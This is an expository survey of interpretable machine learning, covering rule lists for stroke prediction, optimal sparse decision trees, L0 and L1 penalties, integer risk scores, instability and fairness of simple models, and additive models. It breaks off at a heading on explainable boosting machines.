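# Sparsity and modular design as ways to make interpretable models as accurate as black boxes

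## Interpretable models, black boxes and the trade-off between them

A predictive model uses known facts about a new case to estimate something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient will fall ill. An algorithm trains the model on past cases with known outcomes. An inherently interpretable model is one whose structure shows a reader how it turns inputs into a prediction. Some are short enough to fit on an index card. A black box is a model too large or tangled for a person to follow, such as a deep neural network. Many researchers have assumed that an interpretable model makes more errors than a black box. To make models more accurate while keeping them readable, researchers use sparsity, which limits how much a model contains, and modularity, which builds it from parts that a reader can understand one at a time.

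Predicting strokes is one example. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) uses the insurance records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Of these patients, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The records gave each patient's age and gender, and showed which of 4,146 drugs and conditions appeared in the patient's history. Age, gender and each drug or condition are called features. The task is to estimate a new patient's stroke risk from the features alone.

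### The basic model types

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Doctors use one, the CHADS₂ score, to estimate stroke risk by hand. It adds one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. An 80-year-old with diabetes and a past stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

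A decision tree starts with a single test, called a split, such as whether a patient is over 70. The answer determines which branch to follow to the next split, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. A rule list is a one-sided tree, in which each test leads either to a prediction or to the next test. Letham and colleagues note that any decision tree can also be written as a rule list.

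An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each fixed weight with a curve. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, give the general form, to which a constant β₀ is usually added:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

Here each $f_j$ is the shape function of feature $j$, and $g$ is a fixed change of scale that lets a sum of any size represent, say, a probability between 0 and 1. A linear model has to add the same amount for every year of age, whereas an additive model can keep the risk flat until age 60 and raise it afterwards. In an additive model of this form, the effect of age cannot depend on whether the patient has diabetes. Some additive models include a few functions of two features to capture such dependences, which are called interactions.

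An ensemble combines many models. A random forest, for instance, averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. A person could read any one of the trees, but nobody can follow how all of them together produce a prediction.

### A stroke model in seven lines

Letham and colleagues trained rule lists on the stroke data. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, reproduce one of them as an example of a model that people without technical training can follow. In slightly plainer words it runs:

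| Line | If the patient… | One-year stroke risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | has paralysis of one side of the body and is over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | otherwise, has a cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| 3 | otherwise, has had a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | otherwise, has a blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| 5 | otherwise, has had an altered state of consciousness and is over 60 | 16.0% |
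| 6 | otherwise, is 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| 7 | fits none of the lines above | 8.7% |

The reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits. A 66-year-old with a past mini-stroke, but no paralysis and no earlier stroke, stops at line 3, with a risk of 23.8%. Without the mini-stroke, and with nothing else on record, the same person would stop at line 6, with a risk of 4.6%. The order matters because the 4.6% applies only to people aged 70 or under who fit none of the first five lines.

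Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They divided the patients into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. The seven-line lists averaged 0.756, CHADS₂ 0.721 and a random forest 0.774. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of all the rule lists their algorithm had sampled reached 0.775, but a doctor could no longer read it.

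### Inherent interpretability and post hoc explanation

The rule list can be understood as it is, but the forest needs a separate explanation. Many methods take a trained model and produce a post hoc explanation of it, such as a ranking of the features by importance. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) makes the same distinction between "intrinsic" interpretability, which comes from a model's design, and post hoc interpretability, which comes from later analysis.

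Murdoch and colleagues compare the approaches using two kinds of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, or in practice, how well it predicts cases outside its training set. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An analyst who uses an explanation of a forest to learn about stroke may be misled by errors in either the forest or the explanation. Restricting a model's form in advance raises descriptive accuracy and sometimes lowers predictive accuracy. Post hoc methods do not change the model or its predictive accuracy, so the uncertainty they introduce is about how faithfully they describe it.

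Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested whether an explanation holds enough information to rebuild a black box's outputs. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, added up the curves, and compared the sum with the black box on unseen cases. They measured the match by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement on always guessing the average output. Over 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box, SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the features, scored about 0.80. Accumulated local effects and partial dependence, which both plot the average effect of a feature, scored 0.71 and 0.70. LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, scored 0.54. These figures probably understate what a careful user could extract, since a sum of single-feature curves cannot represent interactions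 between features, however good the explanation is. Still, an analyst who read the curves and added them up would miss a good deal of the black box's behaviour. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives such mismatches as one reason to avoid black boxes altogether where the stakes are high.

### Sparsity, simulatability and modularity

"Interpretable" has no agreed definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that much of the field relies on researchers knowing interpretability when they see it. Murdoch and colleagues take a more usable approach and describe separate properties that a model can have or lack.

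Murdoch and colleagues use sparsity to mean limiting the number of non-zero parameters. They mainly have linear models in mind, but the idea also applies to the number of features, terms or splits. A model is simulatable if its intended user can work through and reason about its whole decision process. It is modular if a reader can interpret one or more meaningful portions of that process independently of the rest. Murdoch and colleagues consider modularity less helpful for understanding than simulatability, but still useful.

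A linear model with 1,000 non-zero coefficients is modular but not simulatable, and it is hardly sparse. A reader can look up the coefficient for diabetes and see how much the diagnosis adds to the score, whatever the values of the other 999 features. Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022), in *Model Transparency and Interpretability*, class generalized linear models as a subfamily of additive models, the standard modular case. But nobody will carry out a thousand multiplications to check a prediction. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that a linear model of this sort can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also warns against trusting single coefficients too far, because their values depend on which other features the model includes. The coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether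 the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

The seven-line stroke list is both sparse and simulatable. It is less clearly modular, because the risk on each line applies only to patients who did not match any earlier line.

A random forest restricted to five features is sparse in its features, but no one can simulate it because it may contain hundreds of trees. A claim of sparsity therefore means little until someone says what they are counting. Even then, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, there is no obvious way to compare a model with few features to a model with few stored examples. Lipton mentions a different problem with deep trees, which is that a person can follow the path for one patient but not understand the tree as a whole. A tree with 20 levels can have about a million leaves, but any single prediction takes at most 20 tests.

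Lipton uses a related term, decomposability, for models in which every input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. It is stricter than modularity and excludes models built on anonymous or heavily processed features. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms, and its experiments limit the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. Simulatability can be tested directly by showing people the model and an input and seeing whether they can work out the output, a test Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation.

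### Expressive power and the exact trade-off

The expressive power of a class of models is the range of input-output functions that the class can represent. For example, trees with enough splits can represent interactions that a plain additive model cannot. One common measure for yes-or-no classifiers is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules "predict a stroke if age is above t" has a VC dimension of 1. Some value of t gives a single patient either label, but no value marks the younger of two patients positive and the older one negative. Models that look very different can have the same VC dimension. Letham and colleagues cite a proof that this is true of rule lists drawn from a pool of conditions and a linear model that uses those conditions as its features.

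Restricting a class of models can only reduce the range of functions it can express, but it may not reduce accuracy, because the lost functions may not be needed to model the data. Gambhir and colleagues therefore describe the trade-off as one between interpretability and expressivity. Whether interpretability also trades off against accuracy is more contentious. The statistician Leo Breiman held that accurate models generally need to be complex, Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the literature as still divided. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and its axes have no units.

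An exact version is available. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, pose the problem of finding the best-performing model whose complexity stays within a limit. Write R(m) for the error that model m would make on average on new cases, and K(m) for its complexity, for instance its number of non-zero coefficients or splits. For a family of models $\mathcal{M}$, the lowest error reachable with complexity at most c is

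$$E(c) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; K(m) \le c} R(m)$$

The trade-off is the curve of E(c), the lowest error achievable under complexity limit c, plotted against c. The curve can never rise, because every model allowed at one limit is also allowed at any higher limit. The important feature is where it flattens, because raising the limit further doesn't reduce the error. If E(7) equals E(7,000), for example, the best model under the lower limit is as accurate as the best under the higher one. In terms of sets, a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one (*Disciplining Deliberation*, 2024).

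A toy problem from Bertsimas and colleagues illustrates the trade-off curve. The task is to estimate a child's age from height and weight, which are standardized and have a correlation of 0.9. With no features, the mean squared error is 2.04. The best linear model, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, reduces it to 0.25. Deleting the weight term from this model gives an error of 1.13, but refitting the height coefficient gives a lower one because height can stand in for part of what weight contributed. The best coefficient is then 2.12 − 0.9 × 0.94, or about 1.27, and the error is 0.25 + 0.94² × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.42. The error therefore falls from 2.04 with no features to 0.42 with one and 0.25 with two. Adding the second feature reduces the error by 0.17, whereas a comparison with the deleted-term model would suggest a reduction of 0.88.

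The curve depends on how one measures complexity. Bertsimas and colleagues show two trees that are equally complex by number of splits, with three splits and two errors each, but one is much easier to understand because its first split already classifies most cases correctly.

### Why a gap between two trained models proves little

The deleted-term model makes a general point, which Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set out formally. They treat interpretability as a constraint that narrows a large class of models to a smaller one. The error of any trained model is the lowest error possible in its class plus an excess, the amount by which training fell short of that best. So the measured gap between a simple model and a complex one is

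$$\underbrace{E_{\text{simple}} - E_{\text{complex}}}_{\text{gap between the classes}} + \underbrace{X_{\text{simple}} - X_{\text{complex}}}_{\text{difference in excess}}$$

where X is the excess. The gap between the classes cannot be negative, because the simple class lies inside the complex one. The difference in excess can have either sign.

Part of the excess comes from having limited data. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a standard bound under which this part scales roughly with the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of training cases. It hardly matters when data are plentiful, but when they are scarce, a flexible class can fit chance patterns in the sample. The simple model may then be more accurate, even though the best model in the flexible class is better than the best in its own.

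The rest comes from imperfect search, which can put simple models at a disadvantage. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas made of three "and" clauses joined by "or". If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn a formula in that short form, but an efficient algorithm can learn the same function as a much longer formula. So a good short model may exist even when ordinary training finds only the long one.

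The stroke data show how much the search for a model can affect its accuracy. CART, a tree-growing algorithm from 1984 that picks one split at a time and never revisits its choice, produced trees with an average AUC of 0.704, which is 0.070 below the forest's 0.774. The rule lists scored 0.756, and every rule list is a tree, so roughly three quarters of that gap came from CART's search and not from trees as a class. The same thing happened on a small dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, where the task is to say whether X has won. A tree can represent the answer perfectly, but CART got only 90% of the games right. A random forest got 99%, and the rule-list algorithm, which recovered the eight winning lines, got 100%.

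A single accurate simple model, tested on enough new cases, therefore puts an upper bound on E(c), but a single inaccurate one puts no lower bound on it, because a better simple model may not have been found yet. So the remaining gap of 0.018 between the rule lists and the forest doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using seven-line lists either. Letham and colleagues drew their rules from a pool of about 2,200 conditions, which allows on the order of 10²⁰ different lists of that length, and their algorithm sampled only a tiny fraction of them.

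## Sparsity: models that use few features, terms or splits

### What gets counted

Researchers may measure sparsity by counting a model's features, non-zero coefficients or leaves, and a model can be sparse by one count but not by another. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a screening card for sleep apnoea. A doctor adds up the points on the card and refers the patient for a diagnostic test if the total is above 1.

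| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

On the scorecard, a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and screens positive. The scorecard has five non-zero coefficients but only four features, because two of its items use body mass index. A decision tree can give the same answers, but a natural version has ten leaves, four for men and six for women. A tree that splits 30 times on age alone has 31 leaves but only one feature.

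A small decision tree can represent some functions that no linear score can. Suppose a patient is at high risk when taking exactly one of two drugs, and at low risk when taking both or neither. A tree with four leaves represents this pattern, called exclusive-or, exactly, but no linear score on the two features can. Let the score be c for neither drug, c + a for the first alone, c + b for the second alone and c + a + b for both, with high risk above zero. The two high-risk scores add up to a + b + 2c, which must be positive, but the two low-risk scores add up to the same amount, which must be zero or less.

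Most of the methods below measure a tree's sparsity by its number of leaves. A user study cited in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to that choice. Participants found trees with fewer leaves more interpretable. Among trees with the same number of leaves, they preferred the deeper ones, so depth is a worse proxy for readability than leaf count.

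### What a limit removes

With 20 yes/no features, a patient can have any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different records. A classifier can give each record either label, so there are 2^(2²⁰) possible classifiers, a number with 315,653 digits. Now allow only classifiers that depend on three features or fewer. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features from 20. Three features have eight combinations of values, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. That leaves at most 1,140 × 256 = 291,840 classifiers. (The true number is a little lower, because a function of one or two features appears under several triples.)

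The limit therefore removes nearly all possible classifiers, but it protects against chance patterns. With 10,000 independent training cases, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with 95% probability, that training error and true error differ by less than three percentage points for all 291,840 remaining classifiers at once. An algorithm can then pick the one that fits best with little risk that the fit is a fluke. The unrestricted class has no such guarantee, because 10,000 patients cover at most 1% of the possible records, and an unrestricted classifier can fit those perfectly while labelling the rest arbitrarily.

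Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the data. If six features jointly determine the outcome, the best three-feature classifier may be poor, and more data won't improve it.

### L1 and L0 penalties

The usual way to limit the size of a linear model is to add a penalty to the error that training minimizes. An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount for each non-zero coefficient, whatever its magnitude. An L1 penalty adds an amount proportional to each coefficient's absolute value. Both can push coefficients to exactly zero, but the L1 penalty also shrinks the ones that remain.

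The difference is easiest to see when the features are orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and scaled to the same length. The problem then splits into a separate one for each coefficient. If $z$ is the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give, the two penalized problems are

$$\min_b \; \tfrac{1}{2}(b - z)^2 + \lambda |b| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_b \; \tfrac{1}{2}(b - z)^2 + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[b \neq 0]$$

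The L1 solution moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero, which is called soft thresholding. The L0 solution keeps $z$ unchanged if $z^2/2$ exceeds the price μ and otherwise drops it, which is called hard thresholding. With a threshold of 0.5 (λ = 0.5, or μ = 0.125), the results are:

| Least squares | L1, soft threshold | L0, hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
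| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods select the same two features, but L1 also shrinks their coefficients. The added squared error on the training data is proportional to 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.66 under L1 and to 0.4² = 0.16 under L0. The shrinkage gets worse as the model gets sparser. To keep only the largest coefficient, L1 needs a threshold of at least 1.2, which cuts the 3.0 to 1.8 or less. Rudin, Chen and colleagues give this bias as a reason not to rely on L1 for very small models. Shrinkage can, however, reduce error on new cases when the data are noisy. An analyst can also remove it by refitting the surviving features without the penalty, but refitting can't bring back a feature that L1 dropped.

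L1 is popular because it is easy to compute. Its objective is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at the best solution. When features are correlated, the L0 problem can't be solved one feature at a time, because the value of each feature depends on which others are in the model. Choosing the best 10 features out of 100 then means comparing about 17 trillion sets, unless the algorithm can rule most of them out.

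### Optimal sparse trees

The same idea gives a definition of the best small tree. GOSDT, an algorithm that Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) present in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} \; + \; \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

The user chooses λ, the penalty for each leaf. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 patients, an extra leaf has to correct more than ten errors to be worth adding. Finding the tree with the lowest sum of error rate and leaf penalties is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every dataset. GOSDT avoids most of the work by keeping an upper and a lower bound on this sum for the best subtree for each group of patients that a tree might isolate.

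1. The upper bound starts as the cost of not splitting at all, which is λ plus the errors from predicting the group's majority outcome.
2. The lower bound starts as λ plus the errors that no tree can avoid. If two patients have identical records and different outcomes, any tree gets one of them wrong.
3. The algorithm tries each split of the group, and adds the bounds of the two halves to get bounds for that split. When the bounds of a small group tighten, it passes the change up to every larger group that contains it.
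4. It discards a split once the split's lower bound exceeds the cost of something already found. Suppose the best tree so far has four leaves and 12% errors, a cost of 0.16. If no subtree for women can cost less than 0.10 and none for men less than 0.07, every tree that begins with gender costs at least 0.17. The algorithm can drop all of them without building any.
5. It stops when the two bounds for the full dataset meet, which proves that the tree is optimal. If the user stops it early, the remaining distance between the bounds shows how far from optimal the tree could be.

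GOSDT also avoids solving the same problem twice by storing each result under the set of patients it applies to, rather than the path of splits that led to them. "Over 60, then diabetic" and "diabetic, then over 60" lead to the same patients, so they share one result.

A proof that a tree is optimal helps explain poor accuracy. If a greedy algorithm like CART, which chooses one split at a time, produces an inaccurate tree, the search may simply have missed a better one. If GOSDT proves that a tree is optimal and it is still inaccurate on the training data, the cause is the limit on leaves or the choice of features.

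A greedy search can fail badly on exclusive-or. If the four drug combinations are equally common, half of all patients are at high risk. Splitting on the first drug leaves that proportion unchanged in both groups, so the split doesn't improve prediction. Splitting on the second drug or on an irrelevant feature such as eye colour doesn't help either, so with many features, CART will probably start with an irrelevant one. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows the same problem with continuous features, where greedy splitting completes the tree without errors once the right first split is forced. GOSDT compares whole trees. Its objective is 4λ for the four-leaf tree, which makes no errors, and 0.5 + λ for a single leaf, so it picks the four-leaf tree whenever λ is below 1/6.

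Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, compare greedy and fully optimized trees when the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. For exclusive-or and similar functions, the number of training cases that greedy trees need grows exponentially with the number of features, while fully optimized trees need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Averaging hundreds of greedy trees in a random forest does not remove this weakness. Greedy splitting does well on functions whose effects can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new feature. For example, it can learn a three-way interaction if two of the features also have effects of their own. If one of those separate effects is weak, greedy training needs more data, roughly in proportion to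 the inverse square of the effect's size.

Real features usually carry some signal individually, so greedy methods lose less accuracy on them. Babbar and colleagues cite two comparisons in which optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by one to two percentage points on average, and by up to ten on some datasets. Rudin, Chen and colleagues show a larger than average gap on Monk 2, an artificial benchmark whose rule is that exactly two of six attributes take their first value. The greedy CART tree has 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.4%, while the optimal GOSDT tree has nine leaves and a test accuracy of 73.2%. Both accuracies are low because a tree needs a great many leaves to represent a rule that depends on how many attributes take their first value.

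### Faster searches and larger data

The main weakness of exact methods is scale. In 2021 Rudin, Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features, for a user willing to wait about ten minutes. Continuous features make the search harder, because every distinct age or blood pressure in the data adds a possible split. Some earlier methods skipped any threshold between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues show that this shortcut can miss the best tree. On one constructed dataset, it lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), exact methods that work directly on continuous features reach a depth of only three or four.

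One way around this is to use a black box to guide the search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses from a boosted ensemble, a sum of many small trees. On two datasets, the resulting trees were about as accurate as those from a commercial optimal-tree product, and the search was faster.

Babbar and colleagues save time by choosing splits greedily only in the bottom levels of the tree, where this reduces accuracy little because the groups are small and few splits remain. Most of the computation goes into these levels, since each extra level multiplies the number of possible trees. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches fully over the top levels, assuming that all splits below will be greedy. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal subtrees. In tests with five levels, two of them fully searched, SPLIT took about 10 seconds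 on a bicycle rental dataset where GOSDT took about 1,000, with almost no loss of accuracy. A variant called LicketySPLIT took about one second.

Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, skip thresholds on continuous features that cannot improve on the best tree found so far. If moving a threshold sends 20 patients to the other side of a split, the number of errors in the best resulting tree can change by at most 20. So if a split at age 60 leads to 120 errors and the best tree so far makes 100, the algorithm can skip every threshold within 20 patients of age 60. It searches for the top split this way, using CART to estimate how well the subtrees could perform, and then refines the lower splits in turn. The method trained trees of depth eight on up to 60 million cases. On eight datasets with more than 10,000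 cases each, its average test accuracy was 3.66% higher than CART's. At depth three, on 42 small datasets where an exact method could find the optimal tree, its training accuracy was on average 0.58% below that tree's.

These results are encouraging for trees in general but are weaker evidence for small ones, since a tree of depth eight can have 256 leaves. The method also gives no proof of optimality beyond depth two. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) improves exact search with a strategy that finds better classification trees in the time available and is more than ten times faster for regression trees, which predict a number.

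### Integer risk scores

A risk score is a card like the one for sleep apnoea, with a table that converts the total into a probability. For CHADS₂, the stroke score from the previous section, Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, print a table that runs from 1.9% for a score of 0 to 18.2% for a score of 6. The 80-year-old with diabetes and a past stroke, who scored 4, has a risk of 8.5%. A panel of experts chose the items and points for CHADS₂. An algorithm can instead choose them from data, by solving

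$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w_0 + w \cdot x_i)}\right) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero } w_j, \text{ each an integer from } -5 \text{ to } 5$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 if patient $i$ had the outcome and −1 if not. The quantity in the sum is the logistic loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what happened.

Fitting ordinary coefficients with an L1 penalty and then rounding them is a shortcut that can remove items and distort the weights of those that remain. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding produces 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so half the items disappear and the first no longer counts for more than the second. Multiplying by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions. The user still adds small whole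 numbers, and the conversion table divides the total by 3. Multiplying does not undo the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty.

RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's method, solves the problem exactly. Integer solvers work best with lines and planes, but the logistic loss is curved, so RiskSLIM approximates it from below with a set of planes, adding another wherever the search finds a promising card. The planes give a lower bound on the loss of every permitted card, and the best card found so far gives an upper bound. When the bounds meet, that card is optimal. A hospital can add its own rules, such as a cap on false alarms, and use the proof to tell whether a disappointing card is due to those rules or to an incomplete search. Intensive care units use a seizure score that researchers built with RiskSLIM. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) still describes exact solvers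 for logistic problems as less mature than those for least squares.

FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives up the proof of optimality so that it can run in minutes on a laptop. It finds the ten best one-feature models, extends each by one feature, keeps the ten best, and repeats until it reaches the feature limit. This works if a good five-feature model usually contains a good four-feature model, which is likely but not certain. The algorithm then swaps features to produce a pool of models that are almost as good, tries about 20 multipliers on each, and rounds the coefficients one at a time while checking the loss.

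More recently, *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) changed the objective by optimizing integer scores for net benefit. This measure counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones, weighted by how much they matter. A doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 10%, for example, accepts nine false alarms for each correct one, so each false alarm counts for a ninth of a correct one. On public datasets and a large credit dataset, the scores had high net benefit and ranked cases and estimated probabilities about as well as other methods.

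### Unstable selections

When features are orthonormal, a sparse model can keep or drop each one based on its own coefficient alone, but real features overlap. If two blood tests are highly correlated and predict an illness equally well, a model with room for only one will keep whichever happens to predict slightly better in that sample of patients. Readers who treat the selected features as causes of the illness will be misled.

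In an example from Liu and colleagues, FasterRisk produced two five-item cards from the same training data on breast lesions. Four items and their points are the same on both cards: an irregular shape, a circumscribed margin, a spiculated (spiky) margin and an age of 60 or over. The fifth item is an oval shape on one card and an age of 45 or over on the other. Their test AUCs are 0.853 and 0.859. When two cards are this close, a small change in the data could easily reverse their order, though this example doesn't test instability directly, which would require retraining on many samples.

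For prediction alone, the instability does little harm, since either card works. Liu and colleagues even treat it as an advantage, because a doctor can choose the card that fits medical knowledge or uses the cheaper measurement. For learning about the world, it is better to examine many near-optimal models and see which features recur. On the bicycle data, measuring feature importance across all near-optimal trees used to take 14,330 seconds, and a version of SPLIT reduced this to 194 seconds with almost identical results.

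Models that aren't sparse can have this problem too. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of additive model on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. Three had similar accuracy but differed in how they related race and length of stay to reoffending. Sparsity adds its own risk, because a sparse model can leave out race while correlated features carry the same information, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the data contain no racial pattern.

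### Patterns in rare groups

A size penalty can exclude features or leaves that help only a small group, because they have little effect on the total error. If a rare disease affects 0.5% of patients, a leaf for them can reduce the overall error by at most 0.5 percentage points. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per leaf, the optimal tree will never include that leaf, even if it would correct every error in the group.

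Chang and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing two versions of the same additive model. The dense version cycles through all the features during training, while the sparse version always picks the feature that reduces the error most. The table shows how much higher the sparse version's logistic loss was, for everyone and for selected groups, under the datasets' own labels. Adult is a census dataset for predicting income.

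| Dataset and group | People | Extra loss of the sparse version |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.49% |
| COMPAS, "Other" | 343 | 1.45% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 6.48% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | −2.26% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 5.27% |
| Adult, "Indian/Eskimo" | 311 | 7.13% |
| Adult, "Other" | 271 | 19.05% |

Most of the small groups fare worse than average, which is consistent with the objection. But groups of 31 and 11 people are too small to support firm conclusions, and the smallest group does better under the sparse version. The Adult figures are stronger evidence. Removing race from the dense model for Adult raises the loss by 0.15% overall and by 5.61% for the "Indian/Eskimo" group.

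It is less clear that sparsity itself causes the harm. Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from known curves and measured how well each algorithm recovered them in the worst case. The sparse version scored 22.8 out of 100 and the dense one 38.1. But FLAM, which uses an L1 penalty and relies on fewer features than the dense version, scored highest at 53.8, so the harm may come largely from greedy selection. Where a small group matters, a direct remedy is to give its errors more weight in the objective. GOSDT, for example, accepts a separate weight for each case.

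Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, make a more general argument. They imagine an institution that ranks applicants and admits the best. An applicant's true merit depends only on a list of features and not on group membership, but members of a disadvantaged group less often have the features that go with high merit. A simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average merit. This covers decision trees and models that keep only a few features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two things about any such model that lumps together applicants of different merit:

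- Some more complex model is at least as good at every admission rate, both in the average merit of those admitted and in the share who come from the disadvantaged group. At some rate it is strictly better on both.
- If the simple model ignores group membership, adding it raises the average merit of those admitted and lowers the disadvantaged group's share.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading essays. Suppose a strong essay means a merit of 10 and a weak one a merit of 4, and that 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants are otherwise alike. Half of the advantaged group and a fifth of the disadvantaged group write strong essays. Without the essays, the college treats all 200 applicants the same, and their average merit is 6.1. If it moves the 20 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays to the top and admits 20 people, average merit rises to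 10 and the disadvantaged share rises from a half to 100%. Ignoring essays also gives the college a reason to ask about group membership, which it would not have if it read them. Average merit is 7 in the advantaged group and 5.2 in the disadvantaged group, so the college can raise the merit of its intake by favouring the advantaged group. They see a parallel in "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. A field experiment found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such rules came in.

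The theorem is about true averages, which nobody has in practice. A more complex model has to estimate the merit of smaller cells from fewer cases, and its errors may cancel the gain. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gain is, or that a black box trained on real data would achieve it. In the proof, the improved model may need to use group membership, which the law sometimes forbids. The theorem also assumes that every feature affects merit, so dropping an irrelevant feature does not count as simplification. Integer risk scores mostly fall outside the definition because they give the same total to applicants with quite different features, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan say other kinds of simplicity may behave differently. But a risk score that leaves out the essay has the same problem as the college, because no choice of points can help the disadvantaged applicant who wrote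 a good essay.

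## Additive models: one readable curve per feature

An additive model can use every feature in the data and still be readable, because each feature has its own curve and a reader can study the curves one at a time. Small trees and scorecards are readable because they contain little, but an additive model relies more on modularity than on sparsity, so it doesn't have to drop features such as the essay or the second blood test.

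### The formula, with and without pairs

Statisticians call the additive models described earlier generalized additive models. An extended version also includes functions of selected pairs of features:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The plain additive model leaves out the last sum. $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the average outcome for cases with the given features, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $P$ is the list of chosen feature pairs. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is a probability $p$, and $g$ usually converts it to log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding selected pairs because plain additive models, though readable, were significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. A reader sees each shape function as a line plot and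 each pairwise term as a heatmap, a coloured grid with one feature on each axis.

### How explainable boosting machines fit the curves

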